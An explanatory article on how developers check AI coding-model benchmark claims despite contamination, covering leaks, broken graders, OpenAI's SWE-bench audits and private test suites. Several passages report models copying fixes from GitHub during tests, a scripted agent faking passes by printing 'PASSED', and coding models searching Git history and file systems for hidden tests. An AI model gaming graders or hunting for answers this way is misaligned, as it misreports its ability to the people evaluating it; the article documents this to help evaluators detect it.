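# How developers check AI model capability claims when benchmarks may be contaminated

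## What a benchmark score claims and how contamination distorts it

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If two models attempt the same tasks under the same rule, the one with the higher score should be better at that kind of work. Software developers use these scores to decide which model to build on or pay for.

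Many benchmarks are on the public web with their solutions, and companies train models on text from there. A model that has seen a task or its answer in training, or finds the answer during the test, may pass that task without being able to do the work, which makes its score misleading. Researchers call this contamination. Developers have therefore found other ways to check the claims a model's maker makes. Most of the evidence on how well those checks work comes from programming.

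### From a task to a percentage

The number in a claim like "model X scores 80%" reflects several choices. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader decides whether the attempt passes. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable graders but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. It can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and need checking against human ones.

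A model also cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and context and carries out its actions. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is one example. The published score is the share of tasks passed, either in a single run through the set or averaged over several runs.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known programming benchmark, contains 2,294 tasks built from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. One issue concerns Django, a framework for building websites, whose login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch,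 meaning a set of edits. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed on the old code and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass, to catch fixes that break something else.

Every task also has a gold patch, the change that the project's own programmers made. For the Django issue, it is two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. A model's patch does not have to resemble the gold patch, because only the tests determine whether it passes. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the gold patch edits 33 lines.

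In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review a large sample of these tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in model announcements. A score of 80% means that a model, running in some harness, produced patches that passed the tests for 400 of 500 old Python issues. Readers take away a much broader capability claim, something like "this model can fix four out of five real bugs".

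### How test material reaches a model

Contamination is most direct when the training data contains the test item itself. SWE-bench is badly exposed because its answers are in the projects' public code. Once Django's programmers accepted the two-line fix, it became part of Django, and later copies of the code include it until someone changes it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the fixes were still present in those projects. Models can also recite such material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested for recall and found that GPT-5.2 wrote out the Django fix when given the task's identifier and a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's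 Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other tasks word for word.

Companies filter their training data for copies of test items, but the usual filters look for shared strings of text, so they miss reworded tasks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which is public, for tasks equivalent to test items but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

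The MBPP figure is less worrying than their training experiment. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large body of code will contain many times, and knowing that function is not cheating. For the training experiment, they estimated that such duplicates occur naturally in about 4 items in 10,000, and trained models on invented duplicates of MuSR, a reasoning test, at that rate. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that had no duplicate in the training data. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests.

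Material other than the test item or a paraphrase of it can also reveal the answer. The hidden tests for another Django task require a parameter named "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning drew on Django's release notes, which mention the parameter. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) treat source material as a separate route to contamination because keeping the test private does not prevent it. Their example is a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports that are already in the training data.

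A model with web access can look up the answer during the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised a harder successor to SWE-bench and found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, so it could do about two thirds of the copied tasks unaided, and the other third had inflated its score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had to discard their early runs because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials.

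The last route requires no leaked text. A team that tries many versions of a system on one benchmark and keeps the highest scorer has fitted the system to that benchmark, partly by selecting for lucky passes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) discloses an example in which a method that automatically rewrites a harness used feedback from the same tasks it was later scored on. The paper warns that this makes the comparison with other harnesses unequal. A notice for a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asserts without evidence that AI labs optimise against known benchmarks and report favourable results selectively, a claim that outsiders can rarely check.

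### Broken graders and poor fit

Broken graders and gaming also produce misleading scores, and they call for different remedies. In a SWE-bench Verified task about the code checker Pylint, the hidden tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Faults like this lower scores, while weak tests can raise them. Dan and colleagues describe a task whose tests could pass a storage function that did nothing. They also showed that a scripted agent could earn full marks without editing any source file, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Angulo and colleagues distinguish such gaming from contamination by asking whether the system gained information about the answer or changed what the grader does with an answer already fixed.

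Broken graders are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro are broken. As the "edit_only" task shows, an unfair test can also reward contamination by failing honest solvers while passing a model that has memorized the release notes.

The other fault is that a benchmark's tasks may be unlike the user's own, even if its graders are sound and no tasks have leaked. SWE-bench covers 12 Python projects, with written issues and mostly short fixes. A team that maintains a banking system in Java, or that asks for whole features in a vague sentence or two, learns fairly little from its scores.

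### What a leak does to the number

Exposure to test material does not by itself show that a score is too high. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with similar bug fixes from the same projects that are not in the benchmark. GPT-4.1's accuracy at locating the faulty file was 10 points higher on the benchmark tasks, but the 95% interval ran from -3 to 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) provides firmer evidence from a controlled experiment with 2,048 new tasks that each depended on an invented fact. Singh trained pairs of models so that each model saw the facts for half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task, and rewording the tasks did not eliminate the effect.

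Simple arithmetic shows what governs the size of the effect. Suppose a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, the model passes leaked tasks at rate *r*, and it passes clean tasks at rate *p*. Then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cr*

With *p* = 0.50, *c* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.90, the clean tasks contribute 0.35 and the leaked ones 0.27. The observed score is 0.62, which is 12 points too high. Subtracting *p* from the formula gives the inflation, *c*(*r* − *p*). The inflation is therefore small if the model would have passed most of the leaked tasks anyway, or if few tasks leaked, even when the model passes all of them.

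The second case involves research agents, which search the web as they work. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one on six sets of medical questions. When the agent retrieved a leaked answer, its accuracy exceeded 95% on most of the sets. But it found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one set and fewer than a tenth in each of the others, and the researchers put the overall score inflation at no more than 4%.

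SWE-bench Verified looks more like the first case. Wu and colleagues flagged 326 of its 500 tasks as probably leaked to the model behind the leading entry on the October 2025 leaderboard. That entry had passed 81% of the flagged tasks and 75% of the rest, so removing the flagged ones lowered its score from 78.8% to 74.7%. Even this modest drop overstates the leak's effect, because the formula is accurate only if leaked and clean tasks are equally hard, and the flagged tasks were easier. Tasks that take an engineer one to four hours made up 5% of the flagged group and 14% of the remainder. If the entry had kept its original pass rate at every level of difficulty, the harder mix of remaining tasks would alone have lowered its score to about 76.3%, accounting for more than half of the drop.

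For someone choosing between models, the ranking often matters more than the exact scores. Suppose model A passes 60% of clean tasks, model B passes 50%, and both pass 90% of leaked tasks.

| | Clean pass rate | Score if 30% of tasks leaked to both | Score if 30% leaked to B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Equal contamination narrows the gap from 10 points to 7 and leaves A ahead. Unequal contamination puts the weaker model in front.

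Both outcomes occur with real models. Among the top ten SWE-bench Verified entries that Wu and colleagues examined, removing the flagged tasks produced two ties and no reversals. This is only limited reassurance, because seven of the ten entries ran on models from the Claude 4 family and so probably had similar exposure. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a reversal between two versions of one small model. One version was trained on about 13,700 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks, and the other on 1.2 million clean examples. The clean version scored higher on average, 61.2% to 53.3%, but the contaminated version scored higher on two of the six benchmarks, including a set of mathematics problems, where it led 44.5% to 37.5%.

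Rankings reverse more easily when the leading models all score near a benchmark's maximum, which is known as saturation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the first and third models on one SWE-bench Verified ranking scored 97.0% and 96.2% in September 2026, a difference of four tasks out of 500.

### The same model, a different score

A score can also change without contamination or any change in the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, and one different step early in a task can lead to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

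A model's score also varies with the harness it runs in. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. A company's own harness doesn't always produce the higher score. On another set of programming tasks, *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code and 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a bare harness with a single tool.

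Most comparisons of this kind use one run per harness, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. No harness led across the models, and switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. There were large exceptions with particular models. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points above one of them with a DeepSeek model on a harder set of tasks. A two-point lead in an announcement is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable if the companies used different harnesses or ran the test once.

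Developers have responded to these problems in four ways. Some audit the published benchmarks, repairing bad tasks and closing leaks so that everyone can keep comparing models on the same work. Others write a test suite, often from their own code and past failures, and never publish it. Many people keep a few personal prompts to try on each new model, then form a judgment over weeks of use. Teams with a live product can also measure how models perform there, for instance by randomly assigning users to different models and comparing the results.

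## The case for auditing and repairing published benchmarks

Anyone can download a public benchmark, so its answers leak, but outsiders can also read its tasks, run it on a new model themselves and report its faults. Supporters of auditing think this openness is worth the leaks and would rather repair a damaged public test than abandon it.

### Why keep the tests public

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and compares the results with the scores that developers publish. Rerunning a benchmark this way can reveal a misreported score or an unusually favourable setup, but not contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will do just as well in Epoch's run.

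Outsiders cannot audit or repair a company's internal benchmark. Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, gives an example in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them, and gave no results for other companies' models.

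Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, is mostly a critic of benchmarks. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a post on One Useful Thing, he complains about leaked answer keys but concedes that benchmarks taken together "appear to measure some underlying ability factor", and that better-made tests show the same upward trend. The agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that trains on more of the web exposes its model to more of every public test at once, so leaked answers could raise many scores together. Mollick also notes that the few robust benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, and are little help to someone comparing models on writing or business advice.

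In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up the view of Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt argues from the history of the field in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the institute, and at length in his 2025 book of the same name. Statisticians advised locking test data away. Researchers instead put it on the internet and competed on it for years, which should have ruined it. The accuracy figures were poor guides to accuracy on other data, but the rankings held up. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally also did better on the much larger ImageNet. When researchers trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on a dataset deliberately unlike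 ImageNet, the ranking was the same. A buyer choosing between models mainly needs the ranking, so on this argument a benchmark can be useful even when its percentages are wrong.

Hardt thinks language models have weakened that defence. Each company now trains on its own collection of web text, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this from contamination. Training a model on multiple-choice questions because the benchmarks use them does not leak any answers, and they do not call it malpractice, but it still distorts comparisons between models. They propose training every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), also from Hardt's group, reports that benchmarks of similar skills often rank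 models differently and that equal preparation brings the rankings closer together.

The remedy is not always practical, because the tester must be able to train each model, and companies with closed models allow this only in limited ways, if at all. Giving every model the same practice also does not erase answers that a model has already memorised, so someone still has to find which test questions leaked into the training data.

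### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the test items in the training data. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes how its developers first converted variant Arabic spellings to a single form in both the tests and the training text, so that a missing accent would not hide a match. Their software then split the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and looked for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in a test item. It extended each hit to the full stretch of matching text and scored the overlap, counting rare words more heavily than common ones. The developers reviewed everything that scored 0.8 or higher. In one scan, 111,089 lines matched, but they removed only 15,689 because the rest matched text that did not identify any particular test item.

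A search like this covers only the sources that someone thinks to check. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that an earlier search skipped one pool of logic problems because the developers assumed they used it only for testing. A later search found that 175 of the 450 logic test items (38.9%) shared 13-word runs with the training data. Removing those items changed the scores of individual versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

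Spiesberger and colleagues found that such searches also miss many reworded items, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes the same problem.

Some benchmark authors also add a canary string, a long random code that should occur nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. An outsider can ask a model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a file that included it. This works only if whoever copies the benchmark keeps the code and developers filter for it. A copy of GPQA's data card on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, lists the canary string in a separate field from the question, so a program that reads only the questions and answers will leave it out. OpenAI recommends strict filtering, along with password protection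 for benchmark files.

GPQA leaked in reworded form in 2026. In July, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open German and English model. Part of its training data was supposed to be reworded questions from the training sections of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training section, but Hugging Face files all its questions under the default label "train", and the consortium's software relied on the labels. The model therefore trained on reworded GPQA questions, including the Diamond set, in English and machine-translated German.

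Outsiders found the GPQA questions by reading the published training data. The consortium had documented the fault, dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all 16 models in its comparison by 24 July, eleven days after The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) first covered the release. The models' ranking did not change. The consortium's own audit found the same problem in three more benchmarks, none of which it had used for scoring.

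The problem had not been visible in the scores. Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, a gain within the normal range for its other tests. At launch, the consortium's report had credited the German-heavy training data with a 9.6-point improvement on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model of the same design. Nicolas Flores Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a member of the consortium, cites the incident as evidence that openness works. He has a point, but it applies to very few models. If a company had made the same mistake with undisclosed data, nobody outside it could have found the questions this way.

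### Questioning the model

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to rely on the model's behaviour. The simplest test is to give a model the start of a test item and check whether it continues with the original text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading by language models, did this with two public essay collections, one of them available since 2012. The researchers gave each model the first 150 words of up to 50 essays from each collection and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original. For comparison, they used artificial essays generated after the models' training had ended, which no model could have memorised. They would flag a model only if its overlap was at least three standard deviations above the comparison level.

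They flagged none of the 22 combinations of model and collection. They concluded only that they had found no word-for-word memorisation, and called probes for it weak detectors of contamination. A model can learn an answer from a text without being able to recite it.

More elaborate methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each next token, which tend to be higher for text the model has trained on. The difference for a single test item is too small to prove much, so a method called dataset inference combines the evidence from many items and compares it with evidence from similar items that the model cannot have seen. The auditor needs the probabilities, which companies often withhold, and enough unseen items that really are similar. If the two sets differ in some other way, the auditor can mistake that difference for contamination.

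Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried dataset inference and two related methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In one group of trials, a method called CoDeC flagged all the text, whether or not the models had trained on it, so it was right exactly half the time. Dataset inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right in the same trials, but it had a well-matched set of unseen text for comparison. The researchers conclude that records of the training data remain the most reliable evidence.

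A negative result can also mean that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items *m* that an auditor must test:

*m* ≈ (2.486 / *αe*)²

Here *α* is the share of the benchmark that leaked, and *e* is the gap between a probe's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The constant is for an audit that detects a real leak 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a tenth of the items leaked and *e* is 0.5, the auditor needs about 2,470 items. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so the same probe would reliably detect a leak there only if at least 22% of the tasks had leaked.

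These figures are a rough guide, because the formula failed in the researchers' own trials when it called for small samples. They also found that reworded material produces a weaker signal than exact copies. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a test for reworded leaks that cuts off a model's written reasoning. The test needed 50 to 100 items with token probabilities, and about 1,000 when the auditor had only the model's outputs and no answer key.

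### Replacing old problems with new ones

Auditors can also give a model new problems of the same kind and see whether its score falls. They don't need access to the training data or the probabilities, and the size of the fall is an estimate of how inflated the original score was, which none of the probes provide. The hard part is making the new problems exactly as difficult as the old ones.

The best-known early attempt is GSM1k (2024), a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a public set of school-level problems, in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading companies' models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation.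 But the new problems could still have been harder in a way the matching missed.

A similar problem seems to have affected GSM-Symbolic, a later test that changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The reported scores were lower across 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, so part of any drop could come from harder arithmetic.

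*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) automates the rewriting and adds controls. A language model turns each existing problem into a small program. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, the model writes a template with blanks for the names and numbers, a rule for choosing valid numbers, and code that computes the answer. The code must return the known answer when given the original numbers. The program can then produce new versions at almost no cost. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100.

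They tested 16 models on four benchmarks, two of them from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME: hard, less circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025: hard, widely circulated | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
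| AIME 2024: hard, in circulation longer | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Scores on Beyond-AIME did not fall as well, which suggests that the rewriting itself did not make hard problems harder. Scores fell twice as far on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, even though the rewriting altered the two sets by similar amounts. The ranking on AIME 2024 also changed, with the model GLM-4.6 dropping from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

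This is good evidence that the models were familiar with the older problems, but each AIME set has only 30 problems. The researchers' error margins account for differences between models but not between problems, and a few new versions that happened to be harder would lower every model's score. The pattern recurred when two other language models wrote the new versions, though they started from the same 30 originals. Cheng and colleagues say that confirming contamination would require the training data.

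The method works only where a program can compute the answer, so it does not easily extend to fixing bugs in a large codebase. For shorter programming problems, LiveCodeBench records each problem's publication date, so testers can choose problems published after a model's training data ends.

### OpenAI's two audits

The most consequential audits so far relied on people reading the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had assembled in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these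 tasks were flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the issue, like the Pylint function name described earlier. Another 18.8% tested for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. For instance, one task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of them, but its tests check for all three fixes. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

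The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model had failed them. It did not audit the other 362. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI describes these as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet the top model on one ranking reached 97.0% in September 2026. That model failed only 15 tasks, so if the ranking used the original tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those passes may have been good guesses about an unstated requirement, but it is hard to believe that none relied on memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

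OpenAI tested directly for memorisation by using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, gold patch and hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given too much away.

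As described earlier, all three models recited material from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django username bug, including the exact line numbers, from the task identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word.

Recitation proves that a model has seen a task, but it doesn't show what the model would have scored otherwise. A model that can recite a two-line fix may well have been able to write it without having seen it. OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected tasks, so nobody can calculate from its audit how much contamination inflated scores.

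OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch. That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and according to Ganhotra, OpenAI audited Pro too in July 2026.

This time OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these by running tests and inspecting the code. After a researcher reviewed their findings, the count of broken tasks was 200, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which put the count at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because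 the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

Not all of these faults lower scores. The engineers picked weak tests, which can accept incorrect solutions, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Nobody can therefore correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and the tasks need repair. Dan and colleagues tried to repair them in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which they could do because the tasks were public.

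### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra objects that OpenAI announced its findings without releasing its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone, much as Wu and colleagues did after flagging probable leaks. He proposes a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to state how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what was done to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks.

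Companies already have some of this information. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic disclosed that its screening had flagged some of the problems in three benchmarks it used for Claude Opus 4.7. Such notes give buyers reason to doubt a score, but buyers can't tell from them how much to discount it. A second score that excluded the flagged problems would be far more useful, although the remaining tasks may be harder, as the SWE-bench Verified figures showed.

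Publishing a full audit trail could also contaminate the benchmark further, because a list of unstated requirements contains hints that later models may train on. OpenAI's February report prints several gold patches in full on a public web page. Publishing only each task's identifier and verdict would avoid most of this problem and still let others recalculate scores.

Auditing a benchmark's tasks will not stop a company from deliberately training on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows that such cheating takes little skill. In its experiments, versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, were trained on public test sets and got strong leaderboard scores without meaningful general ability.

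Audits also tend to come after people have acted on the scores. SWE-bench Verified was in use for eighteen months before OpenAI stopped endorsing it, and by then companies had been choosing tools partly based on its scores. The work involved explains some of the delay. The two OpenAI audits required at least 828 and 1,430 reviews by engineers. AI agents should reduce this work, and on SWE-Bench Pro they found most of what the engineers found. But auditors often find unfair tests by looking at what strong models still fail, as OpenAI did with o3, so some faults won't be found until models improve. OpenAI has responded by investing in privately written benchmarks and calling for new ones that experienced developers write from scratch.

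## The case for private test suites

A company that has developed software for a few years can build its own benchmark, because it has a record of what people asked for, what the code looked like at the time and which change solved the problem. Supporters of private test suites argue that a team learns most about a new model by turning this record into tasks and never publishing them. As long as the code has stayed private, no model has trained on the answers. The tasks also match the work that the team will give the model.

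How closely a benchmark matches a team's own work would matter even without contamination, because the gap between two models can vary widely from one benchmark to another. In September 2026 Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, released its own model, SWE-2. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode, Cognition's private benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a public set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A team that wants help with an old billing system can't tell from these results whether the two models would perform similarly on it.

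Real requests also explain much less than benchmark tasks do. Jain complains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that public benchmarks consist largely of bug fixes and puzzles, and that they either penalise valid solutions or add artificial instructions to rule them out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster version of part of a graph library. The prompt lists the features the model can leave out, describes the hidden tests and requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

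Jain works for Cursor. Cursor and Cognition both sell AI coding products and offer their own models, so they profit if customers trust their tests over the public ones. Their methods are still worth studying because any team can try them on its own code.

### From a past bug fix to a graded task

Suppose a company bills its subscribers every month. A support worker sends the programmers an error log with the message "renewals crashed last night, pls fix". The code works out each customer's next billing date by adding one to the month, so a customer who paid on 31 January is next due on 31 February, which doesn't exist. A programmer changes the code to use the last day of the month in such cases, and the fix runs for months without trouble. The team now has a real request with a known outcome, which it can turn into a test task.

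The model should receive the original message and the log. If the team explains the problem properly, the task no longer tests whether a model can work out what the support worker needs.

Next, the team restores the code to the version just before the fix. It also has to hide the later versions, which remain stored in Git, the program that most teams use to record changes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its researchers did this after seeing agents exploit the stored history. They replaced the project's history with a new one containing a single entry and blocked access to GitHub. They kept the real history in a hidden folder and restored it only for grading.

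A hidden folder may not be enough either. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. The models looked through the project's history, then Git's internal storage, then the rest of the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. It is safer to keep the tests and the later history off the machine until the model has finished. Likewise, if the task is to revise a contract, the team restores the earlier draft and removes every email that arrived after the revision.

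Before anyone looks at a model's attempt, the team writes down what a correct solution must do. In this case, the nightly billing job must finish, a customer who paid on 31 January 2026 must next pay on 28 February, and customers with ordinary billing dates must keep them. A programmer turns these requirements into automated tests and confirms that the old code fails them and the real fix passes.

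Those two checks don't show that the tests are fair to other solutions, so a colleague who hasn't seen the fix should solve the problem in her own way. Suppose she uses a ready-made date library and stores each customer's original billing day, so that a customer first billed on the 31st pays on 28 February and then on 31 March. The original fix stores nothing extra, so its next date is 28 March. The team's first tests reject her solution because they use a helper function that exists only in the original fix and expect the March payment on the 28th. Neither the request nor the code requires that function or that date, so the team rewrites the tests to run the whole billing job and accept either date in March.

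The team also needs some wrong solutions, including lazy ones, to see whether the tests catch them.

| Solution | Next payment after 31 January 2026 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | None, because the job crashes | Fail |
| The real fix | 28 February | Pass |
| The colleague's alternative | 28 February | Pass |
| Add 30 days to the last payment | 2 March | Fail |
| Skip customers with impossible dates | None, though the job finishes | Fail |

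If the tests checked only that the job finished, the last two solutions would pass.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar routine for every task in their benchmark. The task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it. The researchers also ask Devin to find new ways to cheat. Finally, the task's author writes four solutions of different quality, and their scores have to be spread across the range from 0 to 100%.

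Automated tests can't measure whether code is readable or a report is persuasive. The team needs people or an LLM judge for that, and it should compare the LLM judge's verdicts with people's before relying on them. Two colleagues could each mark 50 outputs without seeing the other's verdicts or the judge's. How often they agree with each other is a realistic target for how often the judge should agree with them.

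The team should count the judge's false passes and false failures separately, because a useless judge can still have a high overall rate of agreement with people. If people reject 40 of the 50 outputs, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 80% of the time. Counting the errors for each candidate model also helps, since a judge that is lenient towards one model's style can rank the wrong model first.

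### Running the models and reading the results

Every candidate should run in the harness that the team plans to use, with the same tools, permissions and time limit. The team also has to choose an effort level, which controls how much a model reasons as it works and can greatly affect its score and cost. On CursorBench, Cursor's private test suite, Cursor reports that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 23.9% at low effort and 61.4% at extra high effort, while the average cost of a task rose from 28 cents to $8.09.

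Companies choose their own effort labels, so "high" for one model may involve far more work than "high" for another. Comparing models at a similar cost or speed is often fairer than matching the labels. Epoch AI, which republishes the CursorBench results, lists each effort level separately because higher levels cost more and take longer.

After running each task several times to allow for chance, the team has to read the failures. In the billing example, a model might fail because it misread the log, because the test database never started, or because it chose a valid solution that the tests reject. Only the first is evidence about the model. The team should fix the other two faults and rerun every candidate model on the task, including those that passed.

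Surprising successes need the same attention. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional story about a customer, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, recalls that when Claude Fable 5 did unusually well on vaguely worded tasks, he thought it was either very smart or cheating. His team read the records of its work on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had found real solutions.

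The team has to replace old tasks as models improve and its work changes. A task that every candidate passes no longer helps the team choose between them, although it can still show that a later model does worse. The team can draw new tasks from recent work, especially from requests that its current model handled badly.

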